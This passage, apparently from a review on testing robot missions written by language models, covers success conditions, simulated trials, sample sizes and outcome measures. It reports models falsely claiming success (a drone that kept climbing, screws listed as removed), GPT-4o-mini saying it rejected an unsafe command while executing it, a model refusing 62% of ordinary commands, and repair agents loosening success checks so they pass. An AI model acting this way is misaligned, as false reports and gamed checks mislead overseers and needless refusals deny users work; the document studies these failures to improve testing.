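The researchers attribute the stacking failures to ambiguity that remained in the longer descriptions. A function for stacking can also be wrong in more ways. For example, a drive that measures only the horizontal distance between two cylinders has the same value whether the larger one is at the bottom or on top.

These labels depend on the question the expert was answering. The published apple drives came from an ideal description, and they would make a poor test of whether a robot had completed the task, though they may well lead it through the task. Only one expert did the labelling, so it is also unknown how often a second would have agreed.

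The researchers then tested the whole system on a robot with a different purpose, which was to put a red cylinder in a box and to press a green button whenever the cylinder was out of reach. They ran the experiment ten times, with 50 trials each. The robot consistently achieved the purpose in 3 to 4 iterations, which was close to the practical minimum and faster than when it explored only for novelty.

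This is good evidence that the drives can guide learning and that the behaviour is consistent, but much weaker evidence that the behaviour matches human intent. All 500 trials served a single purpose, so if the system had misread it, the robot could have repeated the mistake in every trial. The paper also doesn't specify the test for whether the robot had achieved the purpose. If the test used the generated drives, it could not have revealed an error in them.

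### Success conditions written by GPT-4 in 2023

In *GENSIM*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023) describe an early system that had GPT-4 write whole tabletop tasks for a simulator, including the objects, the instruction and the target positions that earn reward. They checked in turn that each program had correct syntax, that it ran without errors, and that a scripted robot could complete the task and collect the full reward.

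They acknowledge that these checks miss mismatches between the instruction and the task. In one case, the instruction was to put each cylinder on the stand of its own colour, but the code was written to stack as many cylinders as possible on the same block.

Their example code contains another mismatch. The instruction asks for a pyramid in each of four zones, with the colours "red, blue, green, and yellow from bottom to top". But the target positions put the red, blue and green blocks side by side in the bottom layer, with the yellow one above them. A robot therefore earns the full reward for this arrangement but not for the one requested.

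GenSim also asked GPT-4 three times whether to keep each task, and kept it only if the answers agreed. In one published example, two of these reviews rejected the same task, one because it was nearly the same as an existing task and the other because the code ignored the left-to-right order in the description.

Finally, three people checked 30 generated tasks, usually by watching a video to see whether the robot's actions matched the instruction. They passed 80%, 63% and 41% of the tasks. The researchers regard these rates as subjective, and the three people seem to have applied different standards, but even the most lenient rejected one task in five. Current models would probably write better tasks, but the three automatic checks would still miss cases where the robot's actions don't match the instruction.

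### RoboPlayground's validation

*RoboPlayground* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2026), a newer system for block-building tasks, also tests the success condition itself. A person describes a task in ordinary language, and a language model specifies the objects and the range of starting positions and writes a function that returns true for a successful state. The system checks for impossible requirements, such as A on B, B on C and C on A. It then places the blocks directly in the goal arrangement, lets them settle for 50 simulation steps and requires the function to return true. For another 50 steps, no block may drift more than 1 cm, and a vertical movement of more than 2 cm counts as toppling. If a check fails, repair agents may move the blocks, relax the geometric constraints or rewrite part of the success function.

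The researchers compared results with and without validation on 26 tasks:

| Measure | No validation | Full validation |
|---|---|---|
| The program compiles | 96% | 100% |
| It runs for 10 simulation steps without crashing | 12% | 100% |
| "Task success": it passes every stage, and the success function is true in the goal state | 12% | 100% |
| People accept pictures of the start and goal | 96.2% | 100% |
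| A language model's score for how well the success function fits the description | 71.1 out of 100 | 73.6 out of 100 |

The rise in "task success" from 12% to 100% matches the rise in programs that run without crashing, so validation mostly repaired broken code. The score for fit with the description hardly changed, and its average stayed below 80, the scoring prompt's threshold for an aligned function. That score comes from a model and may be unreliable. The people judging the scenes saw pictures, not the function, so they could tell whether the goal arrangement looked right but not what else the function would accept.

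In a separate study, 26 people built tasks with RoboPlayground, GenSim and Cursor, a general AI code editor. Most of them could program.

| System | Usability (out of 100) | Workload (out of 100, lower is better) | Unfinished tasks | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboPlayground | 83.4 | 18.6 | 14% | 69% |
| Cursor | 68.8 | 36.7 | 32% | 23% |
| GenSim | 52.5 | 41.8 | 56% | 8% |

Participants clearly found RoboPlayground easier to use, which matters if people who know what they want are to write their own tests. They also answered a question about whether the generated task reflected the structure they had intended, but the paper's tables don't include their answers.

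### When one model writes the mission and its test

RoboPlayground's main check compares a goal arrangement with a function meant to recognise it, both generated by the same model. Agreement between them shows that the model was consistent with itself. The same is true when a mission passes a test written by the model that wrote the mission.

A successful run shows only that the final state passes the test, which may not mean that the person would accept it. If the model bases both the mission and the test on its own interpretation of the request, the test will accept roughly the same final states that the mission aims for. The robot then passes even if that interpretation is far from what the person wanted, so it can score 100% on the mirrored apples.

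Automatic repair can make this worse, because loosening the success function is often the easiest way to make a failed check pass. A function that returned true for every state would compile, accept the goal arrangement and keep accepting it while the blocks settled. Detecting that a function is too loose requires testing it on a state it should reject, and RoboPlayground's goal-state check doesn't include any.

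Having a different model write the test helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, as with separately written specifications. But a test can be wrong even if its author had no part in writing the mission.

### Errors in hand-written success conditions

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, audited the hand-written success conditions of three simulated benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. They found 61 defects, spread over 49 of the 142 tasks. Forty were phantom successes, in which the condition accepts a run that doesn't fulfil the instruction, and 21 were silent failures, in which it rejects one that does. Similar errors could occur in a test of the apple task:

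| Cause | Defects | Example from the benchmarks | Equivalent for the apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition | 17 | The robot lifts a bottle but doesn't shake it | Not requiring the apples to be on the table |
| Indirect signal | 16 | The gripper has been told to open, but still holds a computer mouse 21 cm above its stand | Treating an "open" command as a release |
| Unstated requirement | 15 | A stapler on the correct mat fails because it is turned by 5° | Requiring the red apple to move first |
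| Loose geometry | 10 | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it | Accepting an apple on the midline |
| Success too early | 3 | Blocks count as stacked while they are toppling | Accepting the red apple as it rolls across the right half |

The errors don't all bias results in the same direction. In RoboCasa365, 17 of the 18 defects were phantom successes, while in RoboDojo, 9 of the 12 were silent failures. A tester therefore can't correct for bad success conditions by subtracting a few points from every result.

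Song and colleagues repaired the success conditions and scored the same runs again. The verdict changed in up to 9.1% of a robot controller's runs, but the controllers' rankings stayed the same. Results on some tasks changed far more. On the "click bell" task, the success rate of the controller X-VLA fell from 95% to 20%, because the original condition had accepted a gripper that stopped above the bell without touching it. Changes of this size matter more than the benchmark averages to someone validating a single mission.

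The 61 defects are a minimum, since the audit tried at most four suspected faults per task. The audit also provides little evidence of how often language models write bad success conditions, and there seems to be no comparable audit of model-written ones. Song and colleagues cite a survey that found researchers report the error rates of such tests far less often than the success rates the tests produce.

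False successes are also hard to remove afterwards. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) tried to separate real successes from false ones in simulated episodes that the robot had flagged as successful. The robot's readings of its own velocity differed between the two by only about one part in a thousand. This difference is detectable in a noiseless simulator but too small for a real robot's sensors to detect.

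### Choosing the test states

Song and colleagues' audit method could also be used to test a generated success condition. A language model first describes what the instruction requires, without referring to the code, and then describes what the code accepts. It proposes states that satisfy one description but not the other, builds them in the simulator and runs the unmodified condition on them. A second model is then given pictures of the scene and the condition's verdict, but not the code.

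The pictures were essential. Of 568 proposed states, 183 produced the predicted verdict, but the second model rejected about two-thirds of these, for instance because the state couldn't occur. Two people later confirmed that the remaining 61 were all real defects, and none of the 50 rejected cases that were checked was one.

Song and colleagues treat any condition the instruction doesn't mention as an error, which is reasonable for a public benchmark. But someone who asks a robot to pick up two bottles may want them held over the centre of the table without having said so. For a robot mission, the tester should therefore check conditions against the reference intent instead of the instruction.

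Before reading the generated code for the apple task, the tester could write down some states to accept, such as apples at the far ends of the correct halves, or a correct layout in which the green apple moved first. The states to reject would include the mirror image, an apple on the floor, an apple still in the gripper and a displaced glass. A condition that handles all of them might read:

```
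x_red > 0.5 and x_green < 0.5
and both apples touch the table
and the gripper touches neither apple
and the glass is where it started
(all true for one full second)
```

The one-second rule and the use of contact instead of the gripper command both come from repairs by Song and colleagues. The line about the glass requires its starting position, so the test can't use only the final state.

Ideally, each bad state breaks only one line. The tester can then delete the lines one at a time and confirm that a bad state is accepted each time, which shows that the states cover every requirement. The tester should count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, because a function that always returns true never wrongly rejects a state. The states are also worth keeping to rerun whenever a model repairs the mission or its test.

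## Designing the simulated trials

After defining a reliable success condition, a tester still has to decide where to run the mission, under what conditions and how many times. One run in which both apples end up on the correct halves shows that the mission can succeed. It doesn't show how often the mission will succeed, or whether it still would if the instruction were worded differently, the layout changed or a person reached across the table.

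### The cheapest simulator that can show the error

A simulator can expose an error only if something it computes differs between a right run and a wrong one. A list of facts can therefore reveal swapped sides but not a slipping apple. It makes sense to start from the error and choose the simplest simulator that can show it:

| Error | Cheapest simulator likely to show it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
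| The program goes to the wrong places | A language model that reads the program and describes the movements | Contact and forces, and sometimes arithmetic |
| An apple left out, a second pick with a full gripper | A list of facts | Slips, collisions and anything nobody listed |
| A dropped apple, a glass knocked over | A physics engine such as MuJoCo or Gazebo | Effects of wrong masses, shapes or friction |
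| The camera takes a reddish patch for the red apple | A physics engine with rendered camera images | Lighting and sensor faults nobody modelled |

The language-model option needs no simulation software. In *LLM-Driven Corrective Robot Operation Code Generation with Static Text-Based Simulation*, Wang, Rong and colleagues (2025) have a model read a drone program and describe the flight it would produce. An evaluator, also a language model, compares the description with the task and reports any mismatch to the model that wrote the program. This removes the need to build a simulated scene, which takes expertise, and to wait for long tasks to run.

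They tested it on 20 tasks of 6 to 19 actions. For correct programs, the descriptions were accurate 97.5% of the time with OpenAI's o3-mini and 100% with o4-mini. These figures are weak evidence of how well the method detects errors, since a model could also do well on correct programs by guessing what the programmer meant. A harder test added programs with at least one wrong action, and the evaluator misjudged 10% of these with o3-mini and about 8% with o4-mini. The evaluator did hardly any better overall with descriptions computed from a real simulator run (92.1% correct, against 91.7%), so most of the mistakes probably came from comparing the description with the task.

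The method is also vulnerable to mixed-up directions. One worked example in the published prompt describes a move of +5 metres along the y-axis as a flight to the west, although the prompt's rules define that direction as east. A tester using this method for the apples would need to check separately that the model could tell left from right.

A list of facts doesn't have this weakness once someone has defined the sides, because the same actions always produce the same state. Gazebo takes more setup, but it works with ROS, the software framework that many robots use. For drones, Wang and colleagues ran the PX4 flight controller inside the simulation, so the generated program had to work with real control software. But their tasks mostly involved flying the right pattern, so the close agreement between text and physics may not carry over to a gripper holding a round apple.

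### A humanoid benchmark in three layers

Testers can also run the same trials at several levels of detail. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind for language models that control a humanoid robot. In the text layer, the language model receives scripted commands and made-up sensor readings. The simulation layer sends the language model's actions to a simulated robot in MuJoCo, and the physical layer uses the real robot.

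The model must obey five numerical safety rules throughout. For example, the robot may move at no more than 30% of its top speed when a person is within 1 metre, and must stop when the person is within 0.5 metres. The benchmark therefore measures compliance with these rules, which is only a small part of what a reference intent covers.

Each session contains 100 commands. The researchers ran five sessions per model with the full conversation history and five with a shortened one, and counted the violations:

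| Model | Text, full history | Text, shortened | Simulation, full history | Simulation, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 | 34 | 29 |
| qwen3:8b | 156 | 51 | 180 | 65 |

The text layer was enough to separate models with few violations from those with many, but it was less reliable for comparing two settings of the same model. Shortening the history nearly doubled GPT-4o-mini's violations in the text layer but slightly reduced them in simulation. The simulation reproduced the ranking of the models and the kind of rule GPT-4o-mini broke, but not this increase, although Bajrami and colleagues describe it as reproducing the text results. They call the simulation results preliminary and have reported only one check on the physical robot, in which it stayed still after someone disconnected its camera.

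Several faults showed up without a physics simulation. In one text session, a person stood 0.6 metres away and the operator asked for 50% speed. GPT-4o-mini replied that it had rejected the command, but it also issued the movement at 50%. Testers therefore have to record the robot's actions as well as the model's replies. The three commercial models also took a median of about 4 to 6 seconds to handle a command with the full history, while the rule on camera failure allows half a second. That delay alone is reason to have a simpler program handle emergency stops.

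The benchmark also counts needless refusals. A larger local model, qwen3:30b, had no violations in simulation, but it refused 62% of all commands. A test that counts only accidents would give a perfect score to a robot that avoids knocking over the glass by never touching the apples.

### A test matrix for the apples

For the request "Place the apples where they belong", the tester can list what might change and use the reference intent to write down the right outcome for each case before any run:

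| What changes | Example | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Red on my right, green on my left" | The correct layout |
| One word that matters | "Green on my right, red on my left" | The mirror image |
| Generation | The same words, with a newly written mission each time | The correct layout |
| Starting layout | Both apples on one side, or already in place | The correct layout, with no movement if it already holds |
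| Objects | No green apple, two red apples, a red ball | Ask or report, and leave the ball alone |
| Sensors | A shifted camera, an apple hidden for a second | The correct layout, or stop and report |
| Actions | The gripper closes on nothing, an apple slips | Try again or report, without claiming success |
| People | Someone reaches across or moves an apple back | No contact, then restore the layout |
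| Requests to refuse | An apple is out of reach | Explain the problem and move nothing |

Testing every combination of six wordings, five generations, eight layouts, four sets of objects, four faults and three kinds of human behaviour would take 11,520 runs. It is more practical to change one factor at a time, which shows what caused a failure, and then add runs so that every pair of values from different factors occurs together at least once. Covering the pairs takes at least 48 runs here, because each of the eight layouts must appear with each of the six wordings. Software can help generate the scenes. For example, RoboPlayground, by Wang and colleagues, turns a description into a family of related tasks, so a tester can vary one feature and compare the results.

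Trials should include sensor and action faults at several strengths. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, on simulated manipulation tasks. When noise in the measured position of the robot's hand went from weak to strong, the success rate of one such model, GR00T N1.7, fell from 59.5% to 16.5%. Shifting the camera reduced it from 63% to 29%. But with distracting objects, success rose from 72% at the weakest setting to 81.5% at the strongest, so testers shouldn't assume that more clutter makes a task harder.

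### Changing the words

Paraphrases test whether the robot copes with different wordings, but the tester also needs edits that change the correct outcome, because a robot that ignores the words can pass a test made only of paraphrases. *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* (2026) gives a method for writing both, which divides an instruction into its action, object, relation, target and attribute. In "put the red apple on the right half", the attribute is "red". A paraphrase must preserve all five parts, while an edit changes exactly one, and the tester scores the edited run against the new goal. A robot that fails after an edit may have misunderstood the instruction or may be unable to do the new task, so the tester should first confirm that it can do that task when given an ordinary instruction.

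Recent results show why the edits matter. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that models with success rates above 90% on a standard benchmark dropped to 0% when the researchers varied the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. The models kept making grasping movements when an irrelevant object replaced the target, and nonsense instructions left their output unchanged. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) replaced either a noun or the whole instruction and checked whether the robot still did the original task. A robot that does so, for example by delivering the bowl when asked for the plate, is repeating a familiar task. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence lowered the success rates of all four models. Replacing a noun often had less effect, and on some sets of tasks it made little difference to two of the models.

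These findings concern models that act directly on an instruction. A language model that writes a mission is less likely to ignore the request completely, but it may hand the steps to a vision-language-action model. A quick test of the whole system is to change "apples" to "spoons" in the request when there are no spoons on the table, and the system fails if the robot sorts the apples anyway.

A tester can attribute a difference in behaviour to the wording of an instruction only if the scene stays the same. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses ten tasks, each with ten fixed starting states. From every starting state, the robot receives the original instruction, a paraphrase and an instruction for a different task. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) likewise fixes the position of an apple and varies the instruction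 to put it on a pan, with versions such as "Onto the pan, place the apple" and "Relocate the fruit so that it sits on the pan." The second version is a fair paraphrase only if there is no other fruit on the table. The model π0.5 was sensitive to such changes in wording, while the researchers' own system handled them well.

The choice of paraphrases can determine the result. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that two established tests of reworded instructions gave conflicting results for the same models. One of them, LIBERO-Para, has 4,092 items, of which 2,963 reword both the action and the object and only 259 reword the object alone, so its overall score could hide a weakness in recognising objects by other names.

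*Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) uses a sensible mixture of original, human-written, model-written and deliberately difficult phrasings. The tester should collect the human-written phrasings from people who will use the robot, since a language model's paraphrases may resemble the phrasing it already handles well. The paper's system also rewrites every instruction before the robot acts. If a mission uses such a step, the tester should compare the rewritten text with the reference intent, because changing "my right" to "the right" could send both apples to the wrong sides.

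### Searching for difficult scenes

A matrix contains only the problems its author thought of. Automated scenario search can find others by changing the scene, running the mission and using the result to make the next scene harder. *Vision Language Model-Based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a search, built with the Spanish manufacturer PAL Robotics for a wheeled robot that works alongside people in warehouses.

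The search starts with a labelled map and a requirement, such as keeping a safe distance. GPT-4.1 describes a plausible situation, assigns jobs to two simulated people, chooses their paths on a grid and checks that the paths are possible. Gazebo then runs the scene. The model receives the positions of everyone involved and a score for how badly the robot violated the requirement, and revises the people's paths up to four times. It then generates new situations, with the earlier ones in its prompt, until there are ten.

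Compared with the same model without feedback or memory, the search reduced the robot's average distance from the nearest object from 3.0 to 0.7 on a route through open floor, and raised average collisions with people from 0.2 to 3.7. On a route close to stacked boxes, collisions rose from 0.7 to 8.0. Delaying the robot was harder, and journey times increased by only 2 to 7%.

The score guides the search, so a poorly chosen formula can misdirect it. Wu and colleagues average the distance to the nearest object over the whole journey. A robot that stays 3 metres from everyone for 20 seconds and then touches someone for half a second has an average of about 2.9 metres, which looks safe. Using the smallest distance instead would reveal the contact. Their printed formula for jerky movement adds up signed changes in acceleration, which cancel and leave only the difference between the first and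 last accelerations. The researchers' code may use magnitudes instead, but anyone copying the formula should correct it.

For the apples, a useful score would be the smallest gap between the robot's arm and the glass. The search could then move the glass, the apples and the person's hand to find layouts where the arm touches the glass.

Searching for collisions produced more varied descriptions but less varied movements on all five routes, so ten reported failures may be versions of the same one. Because the search deliberately targets failures, the share of its scenes that fail doesn't estimate how often the robot will fail at work. Estimating that rate requires scenes drawn from the robot's normal conditions.

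Difficult scenes also need repeated runs, because a single uneventful run is weak evidence that the robot can handle the scene. Wu and colleagues ran the hardest and easiest scenes 30 times each. In the collision tests, the number of collisions had a standard deviation of about 5.6 in the hardest scenes and 2.7 in the easiest, though these figures may include differences between routes.

### Simulated people

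The simulated people in the warehouse walk according to rules that steer them towards a destination and around obstacles. Testing whether a robot understands what someone wants requires simulated people with intentions. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ten such people, spread over five simulated homes, to study when a household robot should ask a question.

Each simulated person has a personality profile, a routine and a memory of earlier days. A language model generates the person's intention for each hour between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. The robot observes the start of an activity and has to work out what help would be useful. The software has a record of the intention, which is hidden from the robot, so it can score the robot without asking a human. This makes it practical to run hundreds of trials.

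The evidence that these simulated people resemble real ones comes from earlier work on the same method, COOPERA. When researchers conditioned the simulation on a real person's traits, the similarity between the simulated intentions and that person's own averaged 0.81, compared with 0.52 for mismatched pairs and 0.55 for a generic prompt. In a user study, participants recognised the same simulated person across different behaviours 76% of the time and matched behaviour to a personality description 71% of the time.

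The profiles clearly make the routines more lifelike. But the 0.81 is an embedding similarity, which can be high for two sentences that differ in an important detail. The comparison also covers only what people do during the day, but a mission tester needs to know how they phrase requests and answer questions. In PACT, the answer to a question always gives the true intention. Real people sometimes say "right" when they mean the robot's left, so the tester could make one simulated answer in ten use the wrong viewpoint and check whether the robot detects the mistake.

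He and colleagues score the robot's questions with a measure they call clarification utility:

U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that helps correctly 90% of the time and asks one question every two steps scores 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.60. A robot that never asks and is right 65% of the time scores 0.65, so it ranks higher. Few people would prefer the second robot if its mistakes broke glasses. For validation, it is better to report accuracy and the number of questions separately, and let the person decide how many interruptions are acceptable.

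### How many runs are enough

If a mission succeeds with probability p, the chance of n successes in n independent runs is pⁿ. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of p for which this chance is only 2.5%:

p = 0.025^(1/n)

| Runs, all successful | Lower 95% limit |
|---|---|
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 36 | 90% |

A mission that fails about half the time could therefore still succeed in five trials out of five, the usual result for a request in the farm-robot study. In *Real2Sim via Active Perception with Behavior Trees Automatically Generated by VLMs* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each wrote a working behaviour tree in 20 out of 20 attempts. Each model's true success rate could still be as low as 83%. Every attempt concerned the same object, so the result doesn't cover other objects.

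A tester who wants to show a success rate of at least 95%, with one-sided 95% confidence, needs enough runs that a mission with exactly that rate would rarely pass them all:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 58.4

That means 59 runs without a failure, or 93 runs if the plan allows one failure. The tester has to choose the plan beforehand, because adding runs after a failure until the figures look better invalidates the confidence level. If someone repairs the mission after a failure, the count restarts from zero.

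These calculations assume independent runs. Runs that share a phrasing, a generated mission or a layout tend to succeed or fail together, and the correlation ρ within such a group reduces the information they provide. For k groups of m runs, the equivalent number of independent runs is approximately:

n_eff = km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The red-cylinder robot test used 10 groups of 50 trials. If the correlation between trials within each group is 0.2, the 500 trials provide as much information as 500 / 10.8, or about 46, independent ones. Adding more trials to the same ten groups could never raise this above 50, whereas splitting the 500 trials into 50 groups of 10 would raise it to about 179. Testing new phrasings, missions and layouts is therefore usually a better use of time than repeating old ones. The 0.2 is only an example, and the tester should estimate the real correlation from a pilot test.

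The humanoid benchmark shows how much results can vary between sessions. In its five text sessions with the full history, GPT-4o-mini committed 0, 6, 0, 13 and 0 violations, although the commands and the sequence of sensor readings were the same each time. A tester who ran only one of these sessions would have had a 60% chance of seeing no violations. Gemini's 500 commands without a violation also came from only five sessions. For estimating how often a whole session passes without a violation, the sample size is therefore five, and the lower confidence limit is 48%.

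### Consistency and correctness

A mission can be consistent and still wrong, for example if it puts the apples on the wrong sides every time. *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems* (2025) reports that a small language model, Llama 3B, planned ten tasks ten times each and failed 97% of the time, with very little variation. Measuring consistency helps to locate a fault, but judging whether the behaviour is right requires comparing it with the reference intent.

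One simple measure is the probability that two runs end in the same kind of outcome. Consider two systems, each tested with ten phrasings and many runs of each. System A gets eight phrasings right every time and produces the mirror image for the other two every time. System B gets every phrasing right in 80% of runs and produces the mirror image in the rest:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
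| Correct runs | 80% | 80% |
| Two runs with the same phrasing agree | 100% | 68% |
| Two runs with different phrasings agree | 64% | 68% |

Systems A and B have the same success rate but need different repairs. System A misreads two particular phrasings, so it should ask a question when a command contains one. System B varies from one generation to the next. Comparing several generated missions before the robot acts might expose System B's problem, but it would never reveal System A's mistakes.

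To separate the sources of variation in a real system, the tester changes one at a time. To test phrasing, the tester changes the words but keeps the layout the same. To test generation, the model is given the same words and writes a new mission. To test the scene, the tester saves one mission and runs it in several layouts. Running that mission repeatedly from the same layout shows how much variation comes from the simulator or the robot's controller.

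*Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) made some of these comparisons on simulated kitchen tasks. Its baseline system succeeded 39.2% of the time with instructions written by the model Fable 5. Rewording those instructions without changing the goal reduced success to 35.0%, and using Gemini 3.1 Pro to write them reduced it to 32.5%. Changing the model that writes the instructions can alter the wording, the steps and their order at once, so subtracting one drop from the other doesn't isolate the effect of the plan. The results also come from a single random seed.

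If equivalent instructions produce plans with different numbers of steps, that is an early sign of inconsistency. *MobiAgent* (2026) gave two planners, both built on GPT-5.4, three equivalent phrasings of each of four household tasks. For disposing of rubbish, the first planner produced plans of 6, 12 and 3 steps, while the second produced 12 steps each time. Across the four tasks, the average gap between the longest and shortest plan was 3.25 steps for the first planner and 1 for the second, which chooses from a fixed list of skills. Comparing the final states and any broken constraints is more informative, because two 12-step plans may do different things and plans of different lengths may reach the same result.

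*SHRIMP* (2026) reports that six participants in a study of a robot-planning tool got different plans from similar prompts. Sometimes a prompt similar to one that had worked led to a failure, because the new plan put the steps in a different order and left the arm in an awkward position. A tester who ran each prompt only once could easily have missed the inconsistency.

### Completed scripts and completed missions

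A large number of runs is of little use if the test counts the wrong thing. EduSim-LLM, a teaching platform that Lu and Zhang (2026), in *EduSim-LLM*, describe, turns a beginner's instruction into Python code for simulated wheeled robots, some of which carry an arm. They tested it on 108 instructions:

| Instructions | Scripts executed successfully | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simple (1 or 2 steps) | 36 of 36 | 90–100% |
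| Composite (3 or 4 steps) | 34 of 36 | 81–99% |
| Complex (5 or 6 steps) | 32 of 36 | 74–97% |

The overlapping intervals leave some doubt about whether longer instructions are harder. If the simple and complex groups had the same failure rate, all four failures would fall in the complex group about 6% of the time by chance.

The more serious limitation is that Lu and Zhang describe no separate check of the robot's behaviour against the instruction. The software ran each script and logged whether execution succeeded, so a script that drives the robot smoothly to the wrong parking area could count as a success. The results support the claim that the generated code usually runs, which is useful in a classroom, but not that the robots usually do what the students meant. Measuring that would require writing the intended final positions for the same 108 instructions and scoring the recordings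 against them.

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams with Large Language Models*, come closer to a measure of intent. Their system, LAN2CB, converts a description into a behaviour tree and then into code for a team of robots. A mission counts as successful if the team completes it as intended, without human help. They ran nine missions five times each, once with the user's own wording and once after rewriting it to fit an expert's template. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

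| Missions | User's wording | Template |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Needing movements absent from the code library, such as a spiral | 11 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| With triggers or complicated dependencies | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| All | 35 of 45 (78%) | 42 of 45 (93%) |

The template probably helped, since results were better with it in all three groups. But the 45 runs in each column cover only nine missions, and if the within-mission correlation were 0.2, they would give about as much information as 25 independent runs. Huang and colleagues also don't explain who decided whether a mission had gone as intended. The language model writes the code that declares a mission finished, so a useful judgment has to come from another source. Because the template changes the user's words, a tester should also check that the rewritten description still matches the reference intent.

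Missions for teams of robots need extra rows in the test matrix. One robot may stop halfway, two may need the same narrow passage, or the person may care which robot does which job. Triggers also need deliberate tests. Suppose a robot should switch to another task whenever it comes within 1 metre of a forbidden area. If no robot goes near the area during a run, the mission can succeed even if the trigger code is wrong, and 59 such successes would provide no evidence that the trigger works. The tester has to start a robot close to the boundary, or place an obstacle that forces it there, and then check that it switches.

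## Judging whether the recorded behaviour matches the intent

After a simulated run, the language model that wrote the mission often reports whether the task is complete. Testers should check that report against a recording of what the robot did, because models sometimes report success when the robot has plainly failed.

### False reports of success

In *AI Large Language Models for control of uncrewed aerial systems*, Crase, Pywell and Rosser (2025) had language models write and run Python code for a simulated quadcopter. A typical command was to climb to 20 metres, fly 100 metres north, return and land. The models could generally do such tasks, but not always at the first attempt. In one failure, the aircraft took off and kept climbing, but the model concluded that the aircraft had flown north and completed every stage.

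Crase and colleagues don't explain the cause or say how often this happened. A script could produce the same false report by sending each command, waiting a fixed time and printing "waypoint reached" without reading the aircraft's position. A plot of the aircraft's altitude would have shown the failure immediately. When the models observed a failed outcome, or the user reported one, they quickly revised the code, and the next attempts often succeeded.

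A model can also misread correct information. *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence* (Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues, 2025) describes SPINE-HT, a planner for teams of ground robots and a drone. The robots send text messages to a language model, GPT-4.1, reporting whether each subtask succeeded. In one experiment, a robot reported that it couldn't complete its subtask, but the model misinterpreted the message and declared the mission a success. The system checks that each subtask is physically possible, but it has no comparable check that the team has achieved the mission's purpose.

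In some systems, most failures are false reports of success. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of a robot that takes apart electric-vehicle batteries. In one mode of operation, 11 of the 13 failures on the harder task were false reports of success. The agent's inventory listed screws as removed when they were still in place.

### What to record

The recording should contain enough evidence to judge the run without the model's account. For the apple task, that means:

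- the position and orientation of every object over time, including objects that nobody expects to move
- contacts between the robot, the objects and the table
- the commands sent to the robot, and the movements that followed
- video from at least two fixed viewpoints, one of them the person's seat
- all messages to and from the language model, including its questions, refusals and claims of completion

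The model's claims are worth scoring separately. CodeActionBench, another benchmark in the review by Li and colleagues, classifies an agent's claim of completion as correct, overclaimed, underclaimed or absent. But the tester should hide these claims from any person or model judging the run. In another study they review, model judges watched clips of a robot losing progress. Adding one log line falsely reporting progress turned correct verdicts into wrong ones 10 to 35 percentage points more often than adding a neutral line. A short warning that the log might be wrong removed most of the effect.

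### Six measures

The tester can compare the recording with the reference intent using six measures:

- **Final-state success** is "yes" if every required end condition holds when the run finishes, and "no" otherwise.
- **Goal conditions met** is the number of end conditions that hold, divided by the total number.
- **Order and constraint violations** count the times the robot breaks a rule about how it should do the task, such as leaving the glass alone.
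- **Unwanted side effects** are harmful changes that the reference intent doesn't mention. To find them, the tester compares every object's state before and after the run and ignores changes that the task requires.
- **Efficiency** compares the time, distance or number of steps with those of a good run.
- **Correct refusal or clarification** records whether the robot refused or asked a question when it should have, and acted without asking when it should have.

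Suppose the two apples start in a bowl, with a glass and a spoon nearby, and the request is "Place the apples where they belong". The reference intent has five end conditions: each apple is on its correct side, each rests on the table, and the gripper is empty. The robot must also leave the glass alone and ask which side each colour goes on.

In run A, the robot asks the question and places both apples correctly in 50 seconds. In run B, it asks the same question but takes a shorter path and knocks over the glass, which pushes the spoon onto the floor. It finishes in 40 seconds. In run C, the robot asks nothing and puts each apple on the wrong side in 38 seconds.

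| Measure | Run A: clean | Run B: glass knocked over | Run C: sides swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-state success | Yes | Yes | No |
| Goal conditions met | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Order and constraint violations | 0 | 1 (the glass) | 0 |
| Unwanted side effects | 0 | 1 (the spoon) | 0 |
| Time relative to a good 50-second run | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Asked when it should have | Yes | Yes | No |
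| Model's report | "Done" | "Done" | "Done" |

The success rate for these three runs is 100% according to the model's own reports, 67% if success means reaching the required final state, and 33% if it means satisfying the whole reference intent. The average share of goal conditions met is 87%. Even from the 67% figure, a developer can't tell what to repair. Run B needs a path that avoids the glass, and run C needs a question before the robot moves.

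The clean run is also the slowest, so efficiency is useful only for comparing runs that are otherwise acceptable. Ravichandran and colleagues measured efficiency only for successful missions. In their physical tests, SPINE-HT succeeded in 87.5% of 16 missions and needed 1.15 times as many subtasks as an expert's plan. When two systems succeed on different missions, the tester should compare their efficiency on the missions that both completed. Otherwise a system could look efficient because it completed only the easier missions.

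### Partial credit

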